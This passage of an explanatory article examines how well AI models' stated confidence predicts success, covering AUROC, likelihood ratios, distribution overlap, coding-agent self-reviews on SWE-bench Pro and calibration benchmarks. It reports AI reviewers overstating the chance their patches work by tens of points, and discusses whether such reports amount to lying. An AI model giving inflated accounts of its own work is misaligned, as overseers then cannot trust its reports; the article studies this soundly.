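| B | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.8125 |
| C | 0.943 | 0.824 | 0.119 | 0.8125 |
| Backwards | 0.45 | 0.825 | −0.375 | 0.1875 |

Real models, too, are sometimes more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on matching texts to their authors' ages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Gemini's stated confidence had a standard deviation of 5.7 points. With so little variation, even if Gemini had been calibrated and right half the time, its average confidence would have been only 1.3 points higher on right answers than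 on wrong ones.

### What a report of 0.9 adds to the base rate

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a single report favors success. It is the share of successes that received confidence c, divided by the share of failures that received it. Bayes' rule says that the odds of success after seeing the report are the base-rate odds multiplied by this ratio. If the model is calibrated, the odds after seeing the report are simply c / (1 − c), so

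likelihood ratio = [c / (1 − c)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Model B's report of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and its base rate of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 6. The counts give the same ratio, since Model B reported 0.9 on 75% of its successes and 12.5% of its failures, or six times as often on successes. For someone who knew only the base rate, a report of 0.9 therefore multiplies the odds of success by six. A report of 0.3 has a likelihood ratio of 2/7, so it is 3.5 times as common among failures as among successes.

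The information a calibrated confidence of 0.9 adds depends on the base rate of success. If 30% of tasks succeed, the report's likelihood ratio is 21. If 90% succeed, the ratio is 1 and the report adds no information. If 95% succeed, the ratio is about 0.47 and the report is evidence of failure, because the task is twice as likely to fail as the average task.

van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, study systems that judge whether two recordings are of the same person. They point out that calibration ties the two distributions together, so that either one determines the other. Model B gives 0.9 to 12.5% of failures and 0.3 to 87.5% of them. Multiplying these shares by the likelihood ratios of 6 and 2/7 gives 75% and 25%, the shares for successes. The two distributions can be identical only if every likelihood ratio is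 1, in which case every report equals the base rate. A calibrated model that varies its confidence at all must therefore give successes higher confidence on average.

The formula works only for calibrated reports. For Model C's reported confidence of 0.80, it gives a ratio of about 2.7, but the true ratio is 2/7, or about 0.29.

A likelihood ratio can also remain valid where calibration fails. Suppose Model B moves to a set of tasks where only 10% succeed, but the distributions of its confidence on successes and on failures stay the same. A report of 0.9 still multiplies the odds of success by six, from 1 to 9 to 2 to 3, so 40% of the tasks rated 0.9 succeed. The model is now badly overconfident, but its AUROC is still 0.8125. A tester has to check whether the two distributions stay the same, especially if the new tasks are of a different kind.

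### Telling kinds of task apart and telling cases apart

Model B's confidence separates successes from failures only because it is higher on easier tasks than on harder ones. Within the easier half, the 45 successes and 5 failures all have a confidence of 0.9, so every success-failure pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC is also 0.5 within the harder half, but it is 0.8125 when the two halves are pooled.

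The same thing can happen when a model answers each question many times. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. For the first question, nine answers are right, and all ten get a score of 1. For the second, one answer is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the score can't pick out the right answers to either question.

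Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits pooled AUROC into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within kinds + (1 − λ) × AUROC between kinds,

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both tasks are of the same kind. For Model B, 750 of the 2,400 pairs are of the same kind, so λ is 0.3125. The AUROC is 0.5 within kinds and about 0.955 between them, which combine to 0.8125. If each question counts as its own kind and the model answers it only once, as on most benchmarks, λ is zero. The pooled AUROC then can't show whether a signal would distinguish a good attempt at a question from a bad one.

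Bulut demonstrated the problem using signals from inside language models working on mathematics. A predictor that used these signals from early in each attempt had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result that Bulut was reconstructing. Within single problems, its AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance. On a separate set of 192,000 attempts, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the attempt reached an AUROC of 0.873.

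Meteorologists identified this problem earlier. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where nobody can predict the weather, so the best possible forecast is based on each island's usual climate. When the climates differ and the forecasts for both islands are pooled, the ROC curve makes the forecasters appear skilled, and their apparent skill increases with the difference between the climates. Hamill and Juras recommend analyzing each climate separately.

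Stated confidence can also be better at identifying which tasks an agent tends to complete than which attempts at the same task will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small Qwen2.5 agent attempt each task in a text-based game of household chores several times, stating at every step its confidence that the attempt would succeed. Over the first three steps, its average confidence on each task distinguished the tasks it tended to complete from the others with an AUROC of 0.825, but the AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task was 0.606. Averaging removes some noise, which slightly favors the first figure, and the second is based on only 20 tasks that had both successes and failures. When steps from whole attempts were pooled, a formula that used only the step number achieved a higher AUROC than the agent's stated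 confidence, because failed attempts ran longer and so accounted for most late steps.

The within-run signal is sometimes stronger. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, pooled AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93, and most models still ranked their judgments better than chance within a single run.

Ranking individual answers better by confidence doesn't necessarily improve the ranking of kinds of task. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tested three small Qwen models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, using token probabilities to measure confidence. They calculated the AUROC and calibration error for individual answers, and checked whether each model's average confidence ranked the benchmarks in the same order as its accuracy.

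| Model | AUROC, single answers | ECE, single answers | Rank correlation, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.681 | 0.331 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.756 | 0.238 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.787 | 0.069 | 0.857 |

Qwen3-4B was better than Qwen3-1.7B on single answers but slightly worse at ranking the benchmarks. This is weak evidence because, with only seven benchmarks, swapping two adjacent benchmarks in the ranking can change the correlation by that much. The third model was best at both.

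Cho and colleagues also estimated each benchmark's accuracy by marking a few of the model's answers. For Qwen3-4B, four marked answers gave an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.235 for the model's average confidence. For Qwen3.5-4B, average confidence had a lower error than 16 marked answers (0.059 against 0.071). A short record of results can therefore often replace a model's confidence for distinguishing kinds of task, but not for distinguishing cases within a kind, which an engineer needs to do when all her patches are for the same login service.

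Which AUROC matters therefore depends on the decision. A new model might have an AUROC of 0.7 within each half of the 100 tasks, with confidence that does not depend on which half a task is in. Its pooled AUROC would also be 0.7, lower than Model B's. Someone choosing from all 100 tasks would do better with Model B, but someone who handles only the harder ones would do better with the new model. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods in this way, and links this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

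Pooling can also hide a kind of task on which confidence is useless. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, measured the stated confidence of 33 models on MMLU. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall AUROC was 0.712, but it was 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485 on natural science. This was the widest spread of any model, but most models' profiles across subjects changed a great deal when Cacioli recalculated them from different halves of the questions.

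### When each measure misleads

AUROC covers every threshold, including ones that nobody would use. A hypothetical Model D gives a confidence of 1.0 to three eighths of its tasks, all of which succeed, and 0.36 to the rest, 36% of which succeed. Like Model B, it is calibrated, with a base rate of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.8125. Someone who wants to accept some results without checking them would prefer Model D, because none of its top group fail, compared with 10% of Model B's. Model B is better for finding tasks to abandon, because its lower group succeeds less often.

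The statistician David Hand has a more general objection to AUROC. It is equivalent to an average loss from errors, but the weights in that average depend on the predictor's own scores, so comparing two models by AUROC applies a different standard to each. Delong and Wüthrich (2026) extend this objection beyond yes-or-no outcomes in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, and prefer the resolution term in Murphy's decomposition. The objection is strongest when someone takes a higher AUROC to mean a lower expected loss, but AUROC still has the same meaning for every model as the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure.

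AUROC estimates are also imprecise when failures are rare. In Cacioli's data, the median number of errors for one model in one subject area was 20, and the 95% interval for the AUROC was typically about 0.20 wide. AUROC can rise because a newer model corrects confident mistakes or because it is less confident in the mistakes that remain. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, it rose from 0.565 to 0.771, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions the older one had confidently gotten wrong. Confidence in the remaining mistakes stayed about the same. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, and average confidence in the remaining mistakes fell from 89 to 81.

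The difference in means is easy to understand, but it depends on the scale. Model C's difference is less than a third of Model B's, although they rank the tasks identically. Exaggerating confidence can also increase the difference. If Model B stated 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, its difference would rise from 0.375 to 0.625 with no new information, and its Brier score would worsen from 0.15 to 0.20. The difference can also be small even when the ranking is useful. The calibrated model that uses only 0.9 and 1.0 has a difference of 0.053 but an AUROC of 0.76, because every task it rates 1.0 succeeds.

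Precision is the share of accepted tasks that succeed, and recall is another name for the hit rate. A precision–recall curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes, and the area under it is a common alternative to AUROC. Precision is closer than AUROC to what a user experiences. When Model B moved to tasks with a 10% success rate, 60% of the tasks it rated 0.9 failed, but its AUROC stayed at 0.8125.

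Because precision depends on the base rate, the area under the precision-recall curve does too. A model that always states the same confidence has an area equal to the base rate, so if 95% of tasks succeed, it scores 0.95 when successes are the cases to find and 0.05 when failures are. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) therefore interprets the area relative to the share of cases in the target class. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) compares results across test sets using the area under the ROC curve instead of precision, because the share of positive cases varied between the sets.

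## What do overlapping confidence distributions show about a self-report?

Overlap is the share of probability that the confidence distributions of successes and of failures have in common. To calculate it, take each confidence value in turn, find the share of successes and the share of failures that received it, and add up the smaller shares:

overlap = Σ min(share of successes given c, share of failures given c).

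On a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum. In the 100-task example, Model B gave 0.9 to 75% of its successes and 12.5% of its failures. It gave 0.3 to the other 25% of successes and 87.5% of failures. Adding the smaller share at each confidence level gives an overlap of 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375. Model A gave every task the same number, so its overlap is 1. Model C has the same overlap as Model B because the two differ only in the confidence values they use as labels. The backwards model also has an overlap of 0.375, since the measure doesn't depend on which group received the higher numbers.

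### Overlap under perfect calibration

Even a perfectly calibrated reporter's confidence distributions for successes and failures usually overlap. Suppose its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that half of all tasks succeed. Tasks rated c succeed with probability c, so the density of confidence is 2c among successes and 2(1 − c) among failures. The lower of these two lines is 2c up to 0.5 and 2(1 − c) after that, and the area under it is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so the distributions share half their area. A quarter of the failures have a confidence above 0.5. Calibration requires some failures at high confidence, since three in ten of the tasks rated 0.7 should fail. Two random confidences differ by ⅓ on average, so the AUROC formula for calibrated models gives ½ + ⅓ = 5/6.

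There is a similar formula for overlap. If C is a calibrated confidence and π the base rate, then

overlap = 1 − E|C − π| / (2π(1 − π)).

For Model B, C is always 0.3 from the base rate, which gives 1 − 0.3/0.48 = 0.375 again. A calibrated reporter has no overlap only if every confidence is 0 or 1 and every one of them is right. (A miscalibrated reporter can also avoid overlap, for example by giving 0.6 to every success and 0.5 to every failure.)

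Overlap also limits how well anyone can guess outcomes from the reports. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) shows that the lowest possible balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates on the two classes, equals half the overlap. With the evenly spread reporter, even the best guesser would misjudge a quarter of the successes and a quarter of the failures.

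### An experiment with near-complete overlap

Kaddour and colleagues found far more overlap than this in their coding experiment. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines in about four files. For each of three models, agents built on that model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. Some agents reviewed the finished patches in the ordinary way, and a second group was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

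| Model | Success rate | Before: mean, AUROC | Review: mean, AUROC | Bug-finding review: mean, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

The ordinary reviewers overestimated success by between 34 and 55 percentage points. When Kaddour and colleagues plotted the reviewers' confidence for successes above a line and for failures below it, the two halves looked like mirror images. Gemini's confidence was close to 100% for nearly all successes and nearly all failures. The plots matter because AUROC can be near 0.5 even when the distributions don't overlap. If half the successes received a confidence of 0.1, the other half 0.9 and every failure 0.5, AUROC would be 0.5 with no overlap.

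The reviews were also less accurate than stating the base rate every time would have been. Their Brier scores were 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude, compared with about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the base rate. The bug-finding reviewers did better, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, but still did worse than the base rate.

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. This asymmetry, which Kaddour and colleagues emphasize, measures overconfidence rather than overlap. It would be even stronger for a model that stated 80% on every task, whose distributions would overlap completely, and for one that stated 100% on successes and 70% on failures, whose distributions would not overlap at all.

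Estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews for all three models, although the reviewers had more information. One task involved a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the agent gave a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a Chromium setting, which it could not look up. The reviewer found the finished patch plausible and gave it 82%, but it failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers anchor on a patch that looks coherent.

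That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The 95% intervals for AUROC before the attempt and in review overlap for both GPT (0.50 to 0.75 and 0.46 to 0.70) and Claude (0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67). The consistent direction across models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three attempted the same 100 tasks.

The overconfidence did not arise because models were judging their own patches either. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, average confidence was too high whether GPT and Gemini judged their own patches or each other's. GPT was more confident in its own patches (74% on average) than in Gemini's (51%), but Gemini was more confident in GPT's patches (91%) than in its own (72%).

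### Falling confidence during the work

The stated confidence of Claude, GPT and Gemini dropped as the work went on. Between the first and last checkpoints, GPT's average fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. The averages for successful and failed runs stayed within about five points of each other throughout, so the drop did little to show which runs were about to fail.

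Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (by 46 points) than in failed ones (by 38), and its AUROC declined from 0.62 to 0.52. GPT's AUROC stayed near 0.53. Gemini is a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but the size of its confidence drop was not significantly related to the outcome. Someone who stopped Claude's runs whenever confidence fell sharply would have stopped successful runs as well as failed ones.

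### Lower numbers or better ones?

Asking reviewers to look for bugs reduced ECE for every model, for example from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The prompt might lower every estimate by a similar amount, which improves calibration when the estimates are too high but doesn't reduce the overlap between good and bad patches. Or it might lower the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones, which does reduce the overlap.

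Kaddour and colleagues separated these effects by comparing each patch's ordinary estimate with its bug-finding estimate. The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so it shifted the numbers without visibly improving how well they distinguished successes from failures. A correction fitted to GPT's ordinary reviews reached an ECE of 0.01, much lower than the prompt's. But with an AUROC of 0.58, such corrected estimates have to stay fairly close to the base rate, as Model A's do.

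For the other two models, confidence dropped more on failed patches than on successful ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. One of the failed patches was meant to make a book identifier appear in search results on the website Open Library. An ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it 85%. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out and gave it 25%. The larger drops on failures suggest that bug-finding reviews add information, but neither model's difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Bug-finding reviews also cost more than twice as much, $0.52 against $0.23 per patch.

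Combining estimates involved a similar trade-off. Using the higher of GPT's estimates from before and after the attempt gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best of any method, but increased overconfidence. Using the lower estimate reduced overconfidence, but the AUROC was 0.57.

### Does the report carry any information?

The simplest explanation for near-complete overlap is that the stated confidence doesn't depend on whether the work is right. A tester can check for a relationship by shuffling the outcomes many times and seeing whether the real overlap is smaller than the overlap in the shuffled data. If it isn't, the next step is to ask the model about the same work in another way, because the first question may not have elicited what the model could report.

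*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found no clear distinction between the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers to single questions, so the overlap is not confined to coding agents. But changing how the question is framed can make a large difference. For one cluster of wrong answers, the models' confidence was close to 0 when the answer appeared to come from the user and as high as 60% when it appeared to be their own, so they were able to report low confidence in those answers.

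Other evidence fits the simple explanation better. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also found poor separation in all six of its combinations of model and question set, and traced the stated confidence to a group of internal components. These components responded to which answer the model had committed to, but hardly at all to whether it was correct.

Training can test whether a model's input contains information about outcomes, since a model can't learn to predict them without it. Hathidara trained a small Qwen2.5 model on recordings of an agent in three text-based environments. The AUROC of its stated confidence was between 0.46 and 0.58 before training and between 0.68 and 0.85 afterwards. Part of the improvement came from tracking how long a run had lasted. With step number and reply length removed, the trained model's AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the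 untrained one. The recordings therefore contained usable information even though the untrained model's confidence reports overlapped. The model may have learned to use that information only during training.

### Answers bunched near the top of the scale

A model may be able to tell good work from bad but hide the difference by reporting only a few high numbers. How much information this hides depends on which confidence levels are merged. Suppose the evenly spread reporter above replaces every confidence over 0.2 with 0.95. That value now covers 96% of the successes and 64% of the failures, so overlap rises from 0.50 to 0.68 and AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.66. If the reporter instead merged all confidences above 0.5 into one value and all those below 0.5 into another, overlap would stay at 0.50 and AUROC would fall only to 0.75.

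Bunching alone does not necessarily make a self-report useless. The stated confidences of the six main models that Dai and Wang tested were heavily bunched, but the models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that stated a confidence of 100 on most questions, had an AUROC of 0.79.

The test is to change the scale and see whether the ranking improves. Dai and Wang measured the ranking with a ratio that compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model performs the task. Moving from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Raising the bottom of the 0–100 scale to 60 lowered the ratio for all six models, which kept answering near the top.

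In the coding experiment, bunching near 100% could explain much of the overlap for Gemini, whose estimates before the attempt averaged 99% and left almost no room to rank one task above another. Bunching is a weaker explanation for Claude, whose estimates halfway through the attempt averaged 37% but still had an AUROC of only 0.52.

### Chance in the outcome

An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Even an observer who knew each task's exact pass rate would then give the same confidence to some successes and some failures, so better self-knowledge could not eliminate this overlap.

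Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe how small the cause of a different outcome can be. They ran an agent built on Qwen3-32B twice on the same fault in Django, a framework for building websites, with the model set to choose the most likely token every time. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. (Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change the output even at this setting.)

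They measured the effect by running several agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an older relative of SWE-bench Pro. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five, so about 37% of the tasks had mixed results. The share was 27% for a stronger agent. More recent models vary too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on two other benchmarks and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

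These figures allow a rough estimate of the unavoidable overlap. Suppose the weaker agent always solves 14% of the tasks, never solves 46%, and solves the remaining 40% half the time. This reproduces all three of its results to within half a percentage point. Out of 100 tasks, the agent would solve 34 and fail 66, with 20 tasks in each total coming from the group it solves half the time. An observer who knew each task's pass rate would therefore assign 59% of the successes and 30% of the failures a confidence of 0.5. The overlap would be about 0.30 and the AUROC about 0.91.

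Chance on this scale can't explain GPT's AUROC of 0.62 before the attempt. For a perfect observer to do no better than 0.62 at a base rate of 35%, the pass rates of two random tasks would have to differ by only 11 points on average, compared with 37 points in the rough estimate. SWE-bench Pro could be more random than the older benchmark. Repeated attempts at the same tasks would show whether it is, if the tester uses some attempts to estimate each task's pass rate and others to score those estimates. Even if every task had a 50% chance of success, the observed pass rates over five attempts would vary widely, and scoring them on the same attempts would make the tasks look predictable.

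Chance is an even weaker explanation for overlap in the reviews. The agent has already written the patch when the reviewer reads it, and the same tests will normally give the same result each time. A perfect reviewer's confidence distributions would not overlap unless the tests were unreliable.

### Errors in grading

Grading errors can increase overlap as well as apparent overconfidence. Some of SWE-bench Pro's tests fail correct work because they require details that the instructions never mention, and others pass wrong work because they hardly check the feature. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated check with human supervision identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a panel of software engineers identified 249.

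VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes an agent that solved a task correctly by writing some logic directly into the main code. Its code failed because the tests imported a helper function that existed only in the original programmer's solution. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks, the most common fault was leniency, but one task required a wrong answer. To pass its tests, code had to evaluate "3 is not one of these values" as false for a list that did not contain 3.

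The effect on overlap is easy to calculate if grading errors depend only on whether the work is really correct. Let a be the share of graded successes that are really wrong, and b the share of graded failures that are really right. Each measured distribution is then a mixture of the two true ones, and the difference between them shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b. As a result,

measured AUROC − ½ = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − ½),

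and 1 − overlap shrinks by the same factor.

VentureBeat reports an audit by the company Datacurve in which SWE-bench Pro's graders rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. It isn't entirely clear what these percentages are shares of. If they are shares of the correct and wrong solutions respectively, then at GPT's measured success rate of 35%, a and b would both be about 0.15 and the factor about 0.71, so the reviewers' AUROC of 0.58 would correspond to a true value of about 0.61. If they are shares of all attempts, the factor would be 0.39 and the true AUROC about 0.71, high enough to be a useful signal. GPT's true success rate would then be about 50%, still well below its reviewers' average estimate of 73%. Bad grading therefore can't account for all the overconfidence, but it might account for a substantial part of the overlap.

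Testers can settle this by regrading the work or removing faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks. On the remaining 26, almost every model's confidence predicted outcomes better than it had on all 50. Most of the improvement was in calibration, so it is less clear how much the overlap shrank. Nobody has published the same comparison for the 100 tasks in the coding experiment, about 30 of which are probably broken.

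### Too few cases

With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the coding experiment can't distinguish a useless report from a moderately useful one. The interval for GPT's reviews, 0.46 to 0.70, includes both 0.5, the score of a useless report, and scores that a moderately useful one would get. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so if the estimate stayed at 0.58, excluding 0.5 would take about 225 tasks.

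Small samples also tend to make the measured overlap too low. Suppose successes and failures have identical distributions over ten equally likely confidence values, so the true overlap is 1. With 22 successes and 78 failures, chance differences in the counts would reduce the measured overlap to about 0.71 on average. For a small set, the overlap after shuffling the outcomes is therefore a better baseline than 1.

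### Why overlap is not evidence of lying

Overlapping confidence distributions cannot show whether a self-report is a lie, because they relate what the speaker states to outcomes, not to what the speaker believes. An honest reviewer who is easily impressed would produce the same overlap as a dishonest one who noticed every fault but did not report them.

The number may also be a good report of something other than correctness, such as the model's commitment to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right, both in four models that answer directly and in four that reason first. Altering the internal activity of Google's Gemma 4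 along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. A reader who takes such a number as the probability of being right will be misled, but not because the model concealed a better estimate.

Even when the confidence distributions overlap, the model may have information about its success that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that in small chat models whose stated confidence is stuck near the top of the scale, the spread of token probabilities distinguishes right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the stated confidence does.

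### How far a report should move the reader

Whatever its cause, near-complete overlap means that the report should barely move a reader from the base rate, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1 where the distributions nearly coincide. Suppose the reader replaces each stated confidence with the success rate actually observed at that level. Whether or not the original numbers were calibrated, the average distance between these success rates and the base rate is

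2π(1 − π)(1 − overlap).

With a base rate of 35% and an overlap of 0.9, the stated confidence moves the estimated chance of success by less than five percentage points on average. The engineer whose reviewer gave a patch a 92% chance of working should then put the chance at perhaps 40%. If GPT's true AUROC were 0.70, the top of its interval, and both distributions were bell-shaped with the same spread, the overlap would be about 0.71 and the estimate would move about 13 points on average.

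The base rate has to be current. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An average confidence of 77% would no longer look inflated for a model that passes 80% of the tasks, but its confidence distributions for successes and failures could overlap just as much as before.

The formula gives an average, so a rare value can be informative even when the overlap is high. Suppose a reviewer gives 10% to five of 65 failed patches and to none of the successes, and its other ratings are distributed the same way in both groups. The overlap is 0.92, but every patch rated 10% has failed. With only five cases this could be luck, but if it held up on more patches, the engineer could reject patches rated 10% without reading them and ignore the other ratings.

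## How informative is stated confidence on questions with known answers?

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better on short factual questions than on the coding tasks. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer trivia questions and state a confidence in the same reply. On the 99 questions left after their grading corrections, the AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for the ordinary reviews of finished patches. Both models were also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Claude, using ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

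However, these questions were easy for both models. DeepSeek got only nine wrong and Claude eight, so moving just one of DeepSeek's errors from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by about 0.11. The averages that Dai and Wang found for six models on standard benchmarks, 0.74 to 0.88, are probably a better guide to what to expect.

Meyer and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate call, for the probability that its answer was true. DeepSeek's average was 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. Its Brier score was 0.132, worse than the 0.083 for a constant confidence of 0.91 and much worse than the 0.042 for confidence stated with the answer. The AUROC was still 0.920, so asking separately hurt calibration far more than ranking. For Claude, asking separately gave a slightly better ranking (an AUROC of 0.959) and slightly worse calibration (an ECE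 of 0.075).

There is less evidence on longer text. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for supported claims and 83% for contradicted ones, with an AUROC of 0.88, but one of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 90%. An automatic checker had flagged 20 claims as contradicted, but 15 of those flags were wrong.

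### ConfidenceBench and a human volunteer

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used harder questions and kept them private so that models could not have seen them in training. Their 200 multiple-choice questions cover spatial puzzles, exact calculations, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a street kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a whole number from 0 to 100 as the probability of being right. The prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess among the four options.

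The researchers compared Brier scores with 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence. That is an odd baseline for a model that gets most answers right, so the table also gives the score each respondent would get by always stating a confidence equal to their own accuracy.

| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
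| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score, but Opus improved on its constant baseline by 0.079 and Gemini by only 0.040. Opus 4.1 scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875 but better than its own constant baseline, so its stated confidence was informative. Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models at the time, scored much worse than its constant baseline. Its stated confidence clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy barely rose with its confidence.

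ffrench-Constant and colleagues did not publish AUROCs, but these improvements set a lower limit on resolution, because reliability error can only make the improvement smaller. Opus 4.6's resolution was therefore at least 0.079. Some of that may come only from telling the four kinds of question apart.

The volunteer answered the same 200 questions with internet access and one minute for each. ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that two models had lower Brier scores than the volunteer, but the margin of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between each model's runs (standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012). Relative to accuracy, the volunteer's confidence was the most informative in the table, with an improvement of 0.103. However, one person is a weak basis for comparing models with people, and the published human figures are slightly inconsistent. The accuracies for the four equally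 large kinds of question average 66%, but the overall accuracy is given as 70.5%.

In a broader comparison now under way, Don Moore of the University of California, Berkeley, asked people and language models to guess how others had answered a survey and to estimate their own and others' performance on that task. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which lists the study as *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, invited forecasts of the outcome until November 30, 2026, and lists no results.

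### The hard–easy effect

Moore also co-wrote the largest of the recent studies, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On multiple-choice questions, each model reasoned briefly and then gave a probability for every option. On true-or-false questions, it gave one probability for its answer. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%.

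That nine-point gap hides large differences between question sets. The table shows the published results for five of the six sets, each averaged over the 11 models.

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
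| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |

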